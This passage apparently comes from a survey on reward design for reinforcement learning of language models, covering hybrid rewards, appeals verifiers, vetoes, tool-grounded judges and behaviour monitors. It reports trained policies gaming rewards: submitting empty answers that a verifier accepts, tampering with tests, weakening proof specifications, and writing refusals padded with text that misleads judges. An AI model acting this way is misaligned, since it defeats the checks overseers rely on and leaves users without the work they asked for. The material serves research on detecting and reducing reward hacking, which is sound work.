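The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With α and β at 0.05, rejected responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. In the example, B gets 0.05, C gets −0.01 and D gets −0.05. A is the only accepted response, so its *u* is 0 and it gets 0.95. As long as α + β < 1, every accepted response gets a higher reward than every rejected one in the same group, whatever their learned scores.

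The second part gives more weight to prompts on which the learned scores vary widely, since Tao and colleagues regard wide variation as a sign that the prompt is difficult and informative. If σ is the standard deviation of the learned scores for this prompt and σ̄ is its running average over prompts, every reward in the group is multiplied by

weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

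The main text sets the minimum weight to 0.5, the maximum to 2 and *k* to 5. The four scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.74. If the running average were 0.54, the weight would be about 1.6.

As written, this second part should have no effect under ordinary GRPO. It multiplies all the rewards in a group by the same weight, which cancels when GRPO divides by their standard deviation. The weight would matter if the software applied it to the advantages, as the paper's phrase "advantage reweighting" suggests, or skipped the division. Tao and colleagues report that adding this part raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on problems with easily checked answers and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math. HardVerify-Math has 250 problems, so the second gain is only about ten more correct answers.

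### What HERO gained

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time, after a short round of fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. They compared HERO with each of its two signals alone. Each cell gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, then on two with hard-to-check answers, in per cent:

| Training problems | AceMath alone | Checker alone | HERO |
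|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1. HERO had the best average in every setting, and its lead was largest when the checker could read the training answers. A second model, OctoThinker-8B, also scored highest with HERO on all six averages, in most cases beating the better alternative by 2 to 6 points.

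The text of the paper reports that training with the checker alone averaged 47.4 on hard-to-check benchmarks, below the starting model. In the paper's table, however, 47.4 is the average on the *easy*-to-check benchmarks, and the hard-to-check average is 54.2, well above the starting model. Training with the checker alone therefore did better on hard-to-check answers than the text suggests. GPT-4o graded Qwen's hard-to-check answers against an answer key, so those scores also include GPT-4o's grading errors.

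The 2025 version compares HERO with plain sums that give the checker a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The best sum scored 58.7 on the easily checked benchmarks and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, close to the checker alone (58.3 and 61.0). HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. This supports the argument for confining the learned score, but the sum with the largest checker weight did worst on the easily checked benchmarks, which doesn't follow from the argument.

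HERO's lead over model-based verifiers was less consistent. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged correctness during training on the mixed problems, the policy averaged 58.0 and 63.3, each less than a point below HERO. When the policy was trained on the easy-to-check problems, the gap was about 4 points.

### When the checker rejects everything

Most of HERO's gain seems to come from ranking responses that the checker rejected. When all accepted responses received one reward and all rejected responses received another, the policy scored 59.4 on easily checked benchmarks and 62.2 on HardVerify-Math. Using the learned reward model to vary rewards only among accepted responses raised these scores to 60.3 and 65.2, and using it only among rejected responses raised them to 61.4 and 68.4.

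Reinforcing the best rejected response could help because some rejected responses are correct but badly formatted, and others contain most of a correct solution. In either case, reinforcing it is better than learning nothing.

The same mechanism removes HERO's protection when it is most needed, in groups where every response is wrong. Suppose A had also been wrong, answering 400 instead of 408, but had kept its learned score of 0.9. B would still get only 0.05, but the group's average would now be about −0.01 and its standard deviation 0.037. B's advantage would be +1.60, nearly as large as the +1.73 that a lone correct response receives. B gets exactly the same advantage from the learned score alone. Narrower bands wouldn't change B's advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

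When the verifier gives every response in a group the same verdict, HERO trains only on the preference model's scores. So does a weighted sum of the two rewards, however large the correctness bonus. Designers can prevent this by giving such groups less weight or by not dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Tao and colleagues offer some evidence that the learned ranking is usually good. In groups where the checker accepted some responses and rejected others, AceMath's median AUC was 0.92, though its AUC was close to chance in 13.7% of groups. These figures measure how well the model separates accepted responses from rejected ones, not how well it ranks wrong answers against each other, which HERO needs when every response in a group fails. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter one gave no clear improvement.

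### Appeals

Another way to recover correct responses is to have a model review only those the checker rejects. A response gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it or if the model overturns the rejection. Huang and colleagues also tried this order of checks, which saves compute because the model doesn't process responses the checker accepts.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a small model, *TinyV*, for such appeals. To measure the need for it, they generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a marked answer but failed a widely used checker. Two larger language models compared these responses with the answer key. Both judged 87,000 correct, which is the 38.5% that Gupta and Joshi cite. The most common reason the checker had rejected them was ordinary language in the answer or key, followed by differences in formatting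 and notation.

A person reviewed 200 of the overturned verdicts and found one mistake, so the labels are probably reliable. False negatives made up over 38% of the rejected responses and under 9% of all the responses generated. The abstract gives the 38% figure as a share of model-generated responses, without limiting it to rejected ones.

These errors waste training prompts, especially at the start. Early in one run, the checker found no correct response for 50% of prompts, while the larger models found none for only 35%. The policy could have learned from the other 15%. Xu and colleagues report that adding their small model improved pass rates by up to 10% and made training converge faster. According to the project's code repository, uw-nsl's *TinyV*, this required 6% more computation.

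Appeals can only add acceptances, so they can never remove a false positive. If the checker accepts a share *f* of wrong responses and the model overturns a share *h* of the correct rejections, the combined false positive rate is

f + (1 − f) × h

On HardVerify-Math, the best checker accepted no wrong responses, while the model-based general-verifier accepted 6.3% of them. Using that model to review the checker's rejections would therefore raise the false positive rate from 0 to 6.3%.

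Besides the 87,000 correct responses, the *TinyV* audit contained about 139,000 that at least one of the larger models labeled wrong, and new false positives could come from this second group. If an appeals model restored 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, it would add 78,300 deserved rewards and 6,950 undeserved ones. If the policy then learned to write wrong responses that the appeals model accepted half the time, a pool of the same size would yield 69,500 undeserved rewards. We can't tell from the audit where a small appeals model would fall in this range, because the audit's labels came from two larger models that had to agree. A gain in pass rates wouldn't show this either.

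The choice of appeals model also affects B. A verifier with the answer key should detect that 398 differs from 408. If the designer instead granted appeals to every response with a learned score above 2, B's appeal would succeed and A would lose its advantage over B.

### Separate axes

A designer can also keep the two rewards separate, calculate an advantage from each and add the advantages. This removes the problem of different scales, because GRPO standardises each reward first. A preference model whose scores range over 30 points then has no more influence than one whose scores range over 3.

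It still doesn't ensure that correctness decides which answers are reinforced. In the example, B's advantage is −0.58 from the checker and +1.60 from the learned score. The total is +1.02, so training reinforces B even though it is wrong. Multiplying the learned advantage by less than about 0.36 would make B's total negative, but this threshold differs from group to group.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* trains a model to write tools using two separate rewards. The first is the share of 16 test questions that a model answers correctly by calling the new tool, plus a format reward. The second is a judge's score for the quality of the code and of the description that tells a model how to call it. A program halves the judge's score if the code and description disagree, and replaces it with −0.5 if the code contains a syntax error.

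Removing the judge lowered accuracy on unfamiliar reasoning tasks from 78.3% to 67.8%, so the judge seems to contribute something the tests miss. But the experiment didn't compare keeping the rewards on separate axes with adding them together, so it gives no evidence that separating them helped.

### Vetoes

A veto overrides every other reward when a program detects a forbidden action. Suppose B reached 398 by replacing the original question with 199 × 2. The arithmetic is right, so it would pass a check of the calculation alone. An audit that compares the question B answered with the original would give B −3, whatever its other scores.

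Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, apply this idea to programs with formal proofs. The policy receives a specification and must write code and a proof that Dafny's checker accepts. It could cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the checker to assume what it should prove. Two audit programs look for these changes, and their findings outrank the proof checker's verdict:

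| What the policy submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

Partial credit depends on how many of the required proof steps, or *obligations*, the checker can confirm. The partial score is a fixed-weight average of the share confirmed in each category, such as the results the program must return or the safety of its memory access. If the checker confirms one of two required results (weight 1) and all four safety conditions (weight 0.5), the partial score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67. The system counts the obligations before the policy starts, so a policy can't improve its score by adding trivial ones.

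This graded reward uses no learned score. It ranks failed attempts by the proof checker's error messages, whereas HERO uses a preference model. In code generation, it raised the share of unseen tasks solved by a 35-billion-parameter policy from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward. When the policy only had to repair proofs, the graded reward made little difference (76.7% against 75.2%). The pass-or-fail reward also required a sound proof, so this comparison supports partial credit but doesn't measure what the audit adds.

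An audit catches only the changes its author listed, and it does not fix gaps in the specification. In another experiment, the policy had to prove a simplified model of the required behaviour and repair the real software project. After training, 88.1% of attempts had a complete proof, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests.

A severe penalty can also make GRPO reinforce wrong answers. In the example, the −3 for B lowers the group's average to 0.125. C and D are wrong too, but their rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 are now above average, so training reinforces both. A veto on cheating therefore needs a separate rule that keeps ordinary wrong answers below correct ones.

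### Choosing the reward by prompt

Developers can avoid the trade-off within a group by using different rewards for different prompts, as DeepSeek did for reasoning and general conversation in R1. Answers to mathematics problems then get no learned score, so a wrong answer can't beat a correct one by being more fluent. The preference model still alone determines the reward for conversation prompts, and habits learned on them can carry over to reasoning prompts because both train the same policy.

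Published recipes don't always give enough detail to tell which signal dominates. In the 2025 version of *Hybrid Reinforcement*, the main text lists a range of 0.5 to 2 for HERO's prompt weights, while the appendix lists 0.4 to 3. The tool-writing paper gives the judge's reward its own coefficient but doesn't state the value where it defines the reward. RewardAgent's weights are all public, but it is hard to tell how much a weight of 1 matters without knowing the range of the preference scores.

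### The component that decides

A second signal removes a false positive only if it can overrule the first. With a gate, the checker determines whether a response gets any reward, so a wrong response that it accepts is still rewarded and may get more for its style. With appeals, only one of the two needs to accept a wrong response. With a weak correctness bonus, the preference model's score dominates, so its bias toward confident errors carries over into the total reward.

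Requiring both to accept a response does reduce false positives. Take a checker that accepts 88% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, and a learned model that accepts 80% and 20%. If their errors are independent, the two ways of combining their verdicts give:

| Who must accept | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker alone | 88% | 5% | 0.83 |
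| Both | 70.4% | 1% | 0.69 |
| Either one | 97.6% | 24% | 0.74 |

Both combinations have a lower J than the checker alone. Requiring a response to pass both the checker and the learned model may still be worthwhile if it removes exploitable errors. But the 1% depends on their errors being independent, and training can make them correlated. If the policy finds a phrase that always passes the checker, and the learned model accepts 90% of the wrong responses containing it, then 90% of those wrong responses earn the reward.

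## Whether tool grounding reduces reward hacking or moves it

A judge that can count words will stop approving reports that are too long. A policy trained against that judge may then write reports of the right length that contain a mistake the judge doesn't check for. To find out whether the tool reduced reward hacking, a designer has to count the wrong responses that still earn the reward after training, including those the tool was never meant to catch.

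### How to tell the two apart

Tool grounding *reduces* hacking if, after equal training effort, an independent measure finds fewer wrong responses that earned the reward. It *moves* hacking if undeserved rewards become more common at another of the four steps (criterion, evidence, reading and score). Both can happen in the same run. Suppose a designer trains two copies of a policy on the bridge report for the same number of steps, one against a judge without tools and one against a judge with a word counter and web search. People then check 1,000 responses from each copy and trace every undeserved reward to a step, with these invented results:

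| Where the error arose | Judge without tools | Judge with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion: the report fails in a way that no instruction covers | 40 | 90 |
| Evidence: missing, outdated or forged | 130 | 40 |
| Reading: the judge misunderstood good evidence | 30 | 25 |
| Score: the software recorded the wrong verdict | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 160 |

Evidence errors fell by 69%, but undeserved rewards overall fell by only 20%, because training also produced more reports that fail in unlisted ways. A team that measured only what the tool checks would greatly overstate the benefit.

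Equal effort matters because anything that slows learning also delays hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests randomly leaving out some rubric items during training, includes a check for this. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. The paper also tracks the reward under the full rubric. If the two judges come to agree more closely only because the policy has learned less, the full-rubric reward will be lower.

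The independent measure is the hardest part to get right because, for open-ended tasks, it is usually another model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid some of this problem by planting known biases in a judge so they can see when a policy starts to exploit one. This works in a laboratory, but developers don't know the biases of the judges they use in practice.

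### Two positions

Some researchers regard programs as free of the errors that make learned rewards exploitable. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, write that the verifier is exact in mathematics and code but a proxy nearly everywhere else. DeepSeek-AI acted on a similar view when it kept learned reward models out of R1's reasoning training. If this is right, replacing a model with a program at any step leaves the policy less to exploit.

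The Qwen team disagrees in *The Verification Horizon*, which argues that every verifier, including a test suite, only approximates what the user wants, so sustained training against it inevitably leads to reward hacking. The paper concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as policies improve, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier alongside the policy.

Both positions are too general. Programs read evidence consistently, yet Helff and colleagues' logic-puzzle policies exploited a program that worked exactly as written. But a checker for 17 × 24 doesn't become less accurate as the policy gets better at arithmetic, provided the policy can't tamper with it. Zhang's leaky test suites also gave undeserved rewards at a steady rate without the policy learning to seek them. The Qwen team's claim is most plausible for the large coding tasks the team trains on, where nobody can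 write down everything the user wants.

### Adding a model to a checker

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with several alternative rewards. One used the math-verify library alone. In the others, a small model used the answer key to review the responses that math-verify rejected. The team used this model both as released and after fine-tuning it to judge answers. As an independent measure, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint against the key. Its grades agreed closely with human annotators' grades (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

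| Reward | Average on six benchmarks at the best checkpoint | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's grades |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 41.0 | |
| math-verify alone | 55.0 | Stayed close |
| math-verify, then the model as released | 57.3 | Stayed close |
| math-verify, then the fine-tuned model | 55.6 | Separated after about 450 steps |

On responses that math-verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave surged while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to submit answers without content, which the fine-tuned model accepted. On a second collection of mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model lowered the result from 58.7 to 55.5.

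The model review was meant to recover correct answers that the program had missed. The version without fine-tuning did so, but training took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where math-verify recognised only 47% of correct answers, adding a model improved the result by 3.6 points. The fine-tuned version made a reading error that the program didn't make. Giving it a fixed answer key did not prevent this, because a model still had to compare the response with the key.

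The released model could also be fooled. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers with 13 kinds of empty or misleading answers on 471 problems. This model accepted between 5% and 26% of the answers of the six kinds in their main results. They suggest that their policy was too weak to discover these flaws during training. Lyu and colleagues' work on exposure supports this explanation, since a policy gains little reward from a verifier error it rarely triggers.

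One learned verifier, xVerify-3B, did hold up. It gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, and it accepted at most 1.1% of each of the same six kinds. When the team used it as the training reward, its verdicts stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives a response more chances to influence the verdict. The verifiers they compared also had different training data, so the lack of written reasoning may not be the only cause.

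### Judges that reason before scoring

When there is no answer key, the apparent benefit of reasoning can be misleading. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges on its 0-to-9 scores, then trained three policies against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

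Most policies trained against judges that scored directly hacked the reward, reaching the highest possible score from the training judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With judges that had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, both scores rose together, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps, so the scores alone showed no sign of reward hacking.

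The team then read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B. The outputs declined the user's request and added text that misled the judge about what the task allowed and how good the response was. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b to target this pattern, without success.

This policy also deceived GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to the baseline's about 90% of the time, which ranked the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. The other two policies scored lower, so training with this kind of judge doesn't always produce such an effective deceiver.

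A study that relied on gpt-oss-120b as its independent measure would have reported an increase in hacking as a decrease. gpt-oss-120b was not really independent, because the training judges had learned from its reasoning and probably inherited its weaknesses. When the team trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, gpt-oss-120b again gave the resulting policies low scores.

A judge's agreement with the standard, gpt-oss-120b, before training did not predict whether using that judge would lead to a visible fall in gpt-oss-120b's scores. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a direct-scoring judge with rubrics reached 89.7 and a reasoning judge reached 89.3, but only the direct-scoring judge led to such a fall. None of these judges used tools, so the study doesn't test grounding, but its result limits what any study can conclude if another language model supplies the final measure.

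### A better judge with the same rubric

The figures Gupta and Joshi cite for a weak medical judge come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The study's design separates reading errors from criterion errors. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained with the same rubrics against either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models regraded the same rubric items. In a separate comparison, frontier models judged whole answers without seeing the rubric.

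| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly credited items that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many reading errors as the weak one. Both made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. For example, they accepted one of two required facts as enough or treated an implied claim as stated.

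Quality still fell, apparently because the rubrics gave too little weight to errors and unwanted content. In the medical run with the strong judge, answers became more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9% covered errors or unwanted content, so a policy could collect most of the reward by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as correlational because they didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

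These criterion errors were also present with the weak judge, so they are not hacking that moved. With the strong judge, better reading cut the fall in quality by more than half. The exact sizes are uncertain because each setting had only one training run.

Tools would help little with this remainder, because even a tool that verifies every rubric item perfectly can't find a fault the rubric omits. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that most remedies act during training and leave the rubric's defects in place. It instead repairs the rubric, where these errors arise, before training starts.

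The medical and science runs also produced a warning sign that can be measured without a second judge. The team had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much lower a probability it assigned to the same responses without the rubric. With the weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising, so it didn't indicate when to stop.

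### Evidence that the policy cannot influence

A judge without tools or an answer key can base its verdict on little besides the answer itself. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* trained Qwen3-4B with such a judge. The model answered grade-school mathematics questions, judged its own answers, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. The experiment restricted the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so many of the answers it judged during training were wrong.

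After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed near 20%, so at least 78% of the accepted answers were wrong. The judge's J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers, although they had played no part in training. When the reward required judges from three families to agree, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted still rose from 41% to 73%.

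Changing the judge's procedure worked much better than adding judges. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the same model had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. In a further run, which used the judge's verdicts as the reward, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

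This is a clear reduction by the test above, because the experiment checked every answer against a key that no judge saw. Accuracy stayed about the same, however, so less hacking doesn't necessarily mean more learning.

The judge's own answer, like a calculator's result for a tool-grounded judge, is evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive the policy's answer is. If that independence is why it helps, a tool should help only to the extent that the policy can't influence its result, and a search that returns the policy's own claims would add nothing.

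The procedure also needs a judge that can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these questions when allowed to reason. On programming problems, the smallest judge did slightly worse when it wrote its own solution first. Even with the vulnerable reward, hacking occurred in only three of five runs when Gemma-3-12B replaced Qwen, which suggests that it isn't inevitable, at least in short runs.

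### A judge that operates a live browser

Web pages are a natural test for grounding because a page can look right in a screenshot and fail when someone clicks a button. *The Verification Horizon* compares three rewards for a policy that writes such pages. Two are *static* and rely on screenshots or source code. The third is an *interactive judge* that works in three stages:

1. A model reads the rubric and a description of the page, and plans a full list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling or filling in a form.
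2. A program carries out the actions in a live browser and records what happens.
3. Another model scores the recording against the rubric, with the source code as additional evidence.

Policies trained with reinforcement learning against static judges wrote longer and longer code, which raised their rewards. Policies trained against the interactive judge got higher test scores, and their code length stayed stable. This is the most direct evidence that grounding can remove a particular kind of hacking. The team attributes the difference to basing the reward on what the page does. That seems mostly right, although the final model still sees the source code.

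The comparison is only a partial test. The paper presents it as training curves, and stable code length doesn't rule out new errors elsewhere, because writing longer code is only one way to exploit a judge. The planner chooses every action in advance from information about the policy's own page, so faults that those actions never trigger could go unpenalized. A page with a working menu and a broken checkout would pass if no action reached the checkout, which would be an evidence error even though all the evidence was genuine.

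Human evaluators did assess a related use of the judge, in which a Qwen model wrote four pages per task and was fine-tuned on those the interactive judge preferred. The model's score rose from 78 to 84. The human evaluation is independent of the judge, but the baseline was the model without this fine-tuning, so the gain doesn't show how much the browser contributed beyond what a static judge would have. Choosing among four pages also puts much less optimization pressure on a judge than reinforcement learning does.

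Static agreement with people would have been a poor guide here too. The team's static rubric judges ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91, but matched people's verdicts on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons between pages. GRPO depends on comparisons between individual responses, so a judge that ranks models well can still provide a weak reward.

### Tests with a behaviour monitor

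For software repair, the Qwen team started with a reward based on running real tests. The team had removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access where the task didn't need it. Agents still retrieved some form of the published solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60.0% overall.

Attempts in which agents tampered with the tests or the software around them passed less often than average. The team takes this as a sign that its precautions made tampering less useful. But agents may tamper mostly when they are already failing, in which case tampering could still help them.

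The team added a *behaviour monitor* to address the remaining shortcuts. It checks the record of commands, network requests and edits against a list of patterns, and lowers the reward when it finds a match. After each stretch of training, a model reviews recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list. The figures below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and the last row is the sum of the two above it.

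| Attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, not flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Measured by the tests alone, the monitor made the policy almost 8 points worse. Without the monitor, the total stayed high late in training while the clean share fell sharply. A program ran real code throughout, so grounding in tests did not stop the policy from obtaining rewards by other means.

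The "clean" and "hacked" figures come from the monitor itself, so they aren't an independent measure of behaviour. If the policy learned shortcuts that the monitor misses, they would count as clean successes. The monitor could also flag honest work, which would understate the clean share in the first column. A large real improvement is the more likely explanation, because the team kept updating the list. Confirming it would require having people read a sample of the clean attempts, or rerunning the tasks with every known source of the solution out of reach. The paper's introduction credits the monitor together with a filter for badly specified tasks, but this comparison varies only the monitor.

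### Breaking one step at a time

The experiments so far change several things at once, but Arunkumar and colleagues built a task with an exact true reward and then damaged one part of the reward at a time. A list of access rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The policy has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward falls if the policy omits a feature that mattered or cites one that didn't.

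Before training, the team measured each damaged verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The team then trained a policy of about 4 billion parameters against each verifier for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where the table lists two scores, they come from two runs. The assignment to steps follows the four-step scheme used here.

| What the verifier gets wrong | Step | Selection error | True score after training |
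|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | Criterion | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Accepts any sufficient set of features, however many extras it has | Criterion | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Penalises omissions but not extras | Criterion | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Has an outdated copy of the rules, with one missing | Criterion | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misrecords each feature 5% of the time | Evidence | 0.043 | 0.821 |
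| Misrecords each feature 15% of the time | Evidence | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses a language model to extract the cited features | Evidence | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Confuses related features | Reading | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

No single step is always the most harmful. In the table, scores range from 0.639 to 0.875 after criterion errors and from 0.648 to 0.865 after evidence errors. Selection error is a better guide to harm because GRPO-style training depends on ranking. The outdated rules produced scores that were far too low, but they mostly ranked explanations correctly.

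The direction of the error also matters. The verifier that ignored extra features overrated padded explanations, and the policy learned to pad them. In one run, the policy went from citing about five features to nearly nine. In the other run, the verifier reported a score of 0.940 on new cases when the true score was 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every response full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

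The team summarised the pattern in a formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps in which rewards differ

Damage is the true score lost compared with exact rewards. β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate responses and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With a selection error of 0.2 and differing rewards in 60% of steps, the predicted damage is 0.22 for an overrating verifier and 0.09 for an underrating one. This fits the earlier results on exploitable errors.

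The formula's numbers should not be used for other setups. In ten further runs with different software and models, the verifier that allowed extra features always did some harm, but the damage was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. None of the explanations the team tested accounted for the difference. The finding that overrating does more harm than underrating held up better, though with a wide margin of error.

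Two rows of the table give the most useful comparison for tool grounding. One verifier was a program with exact evidence, but it accepted padding and lowered the policy's true score. The other used a language model to collect its evidence but had a sound criterion, and its policy did as well as those trained with exact rewards. Replacing that language model with a program would have gained nothing here. This conclusion rests on one run with one model as judge, on a task where citations are easy to extract. In agent tasks, where *AJ-Bench* found frequent misreadings, better evidence and reading could matter much more.

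The same study gives another reason not to rely on a single summary score. When the team tested its policies on real access rules, the policy that had learned to pad its citations got the highest overall score, because citing nearly everything happens to score well on those rules. Only its low precision showed that it was still padding.

### Training studies of tool-using judges

At least two studies have trained models using *agentic verification*, in which the verifier acts in an environment before it decides. The Qwen team used its interactive judge as a reward in reinforcement learning, and Zeng and colleagues trained a coding policy on the verdicts of a model that searched the project's files. Gupta and Joshi state in their survey that no such training studies exist yet, which, taken literally, is no longer true.

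The survey still identifies a real gap in the evidence. The browser experiment reports test scores and code length, and the coding experiment reports how many tasks the policy solved after 50 steps. Neither result shows how many wrong responses earned the reward, or at which step the verifier went wrong. A study could measure both by training the same policy twice against the same judge, once with the judge's tools and once without, while keeping the number of training steps, the rubric and the instructions identical. People would then check a sample of the rewarded responses from several points in each run. The sample would have to include responses that no tool had flagged, since displaced errors would appear there.
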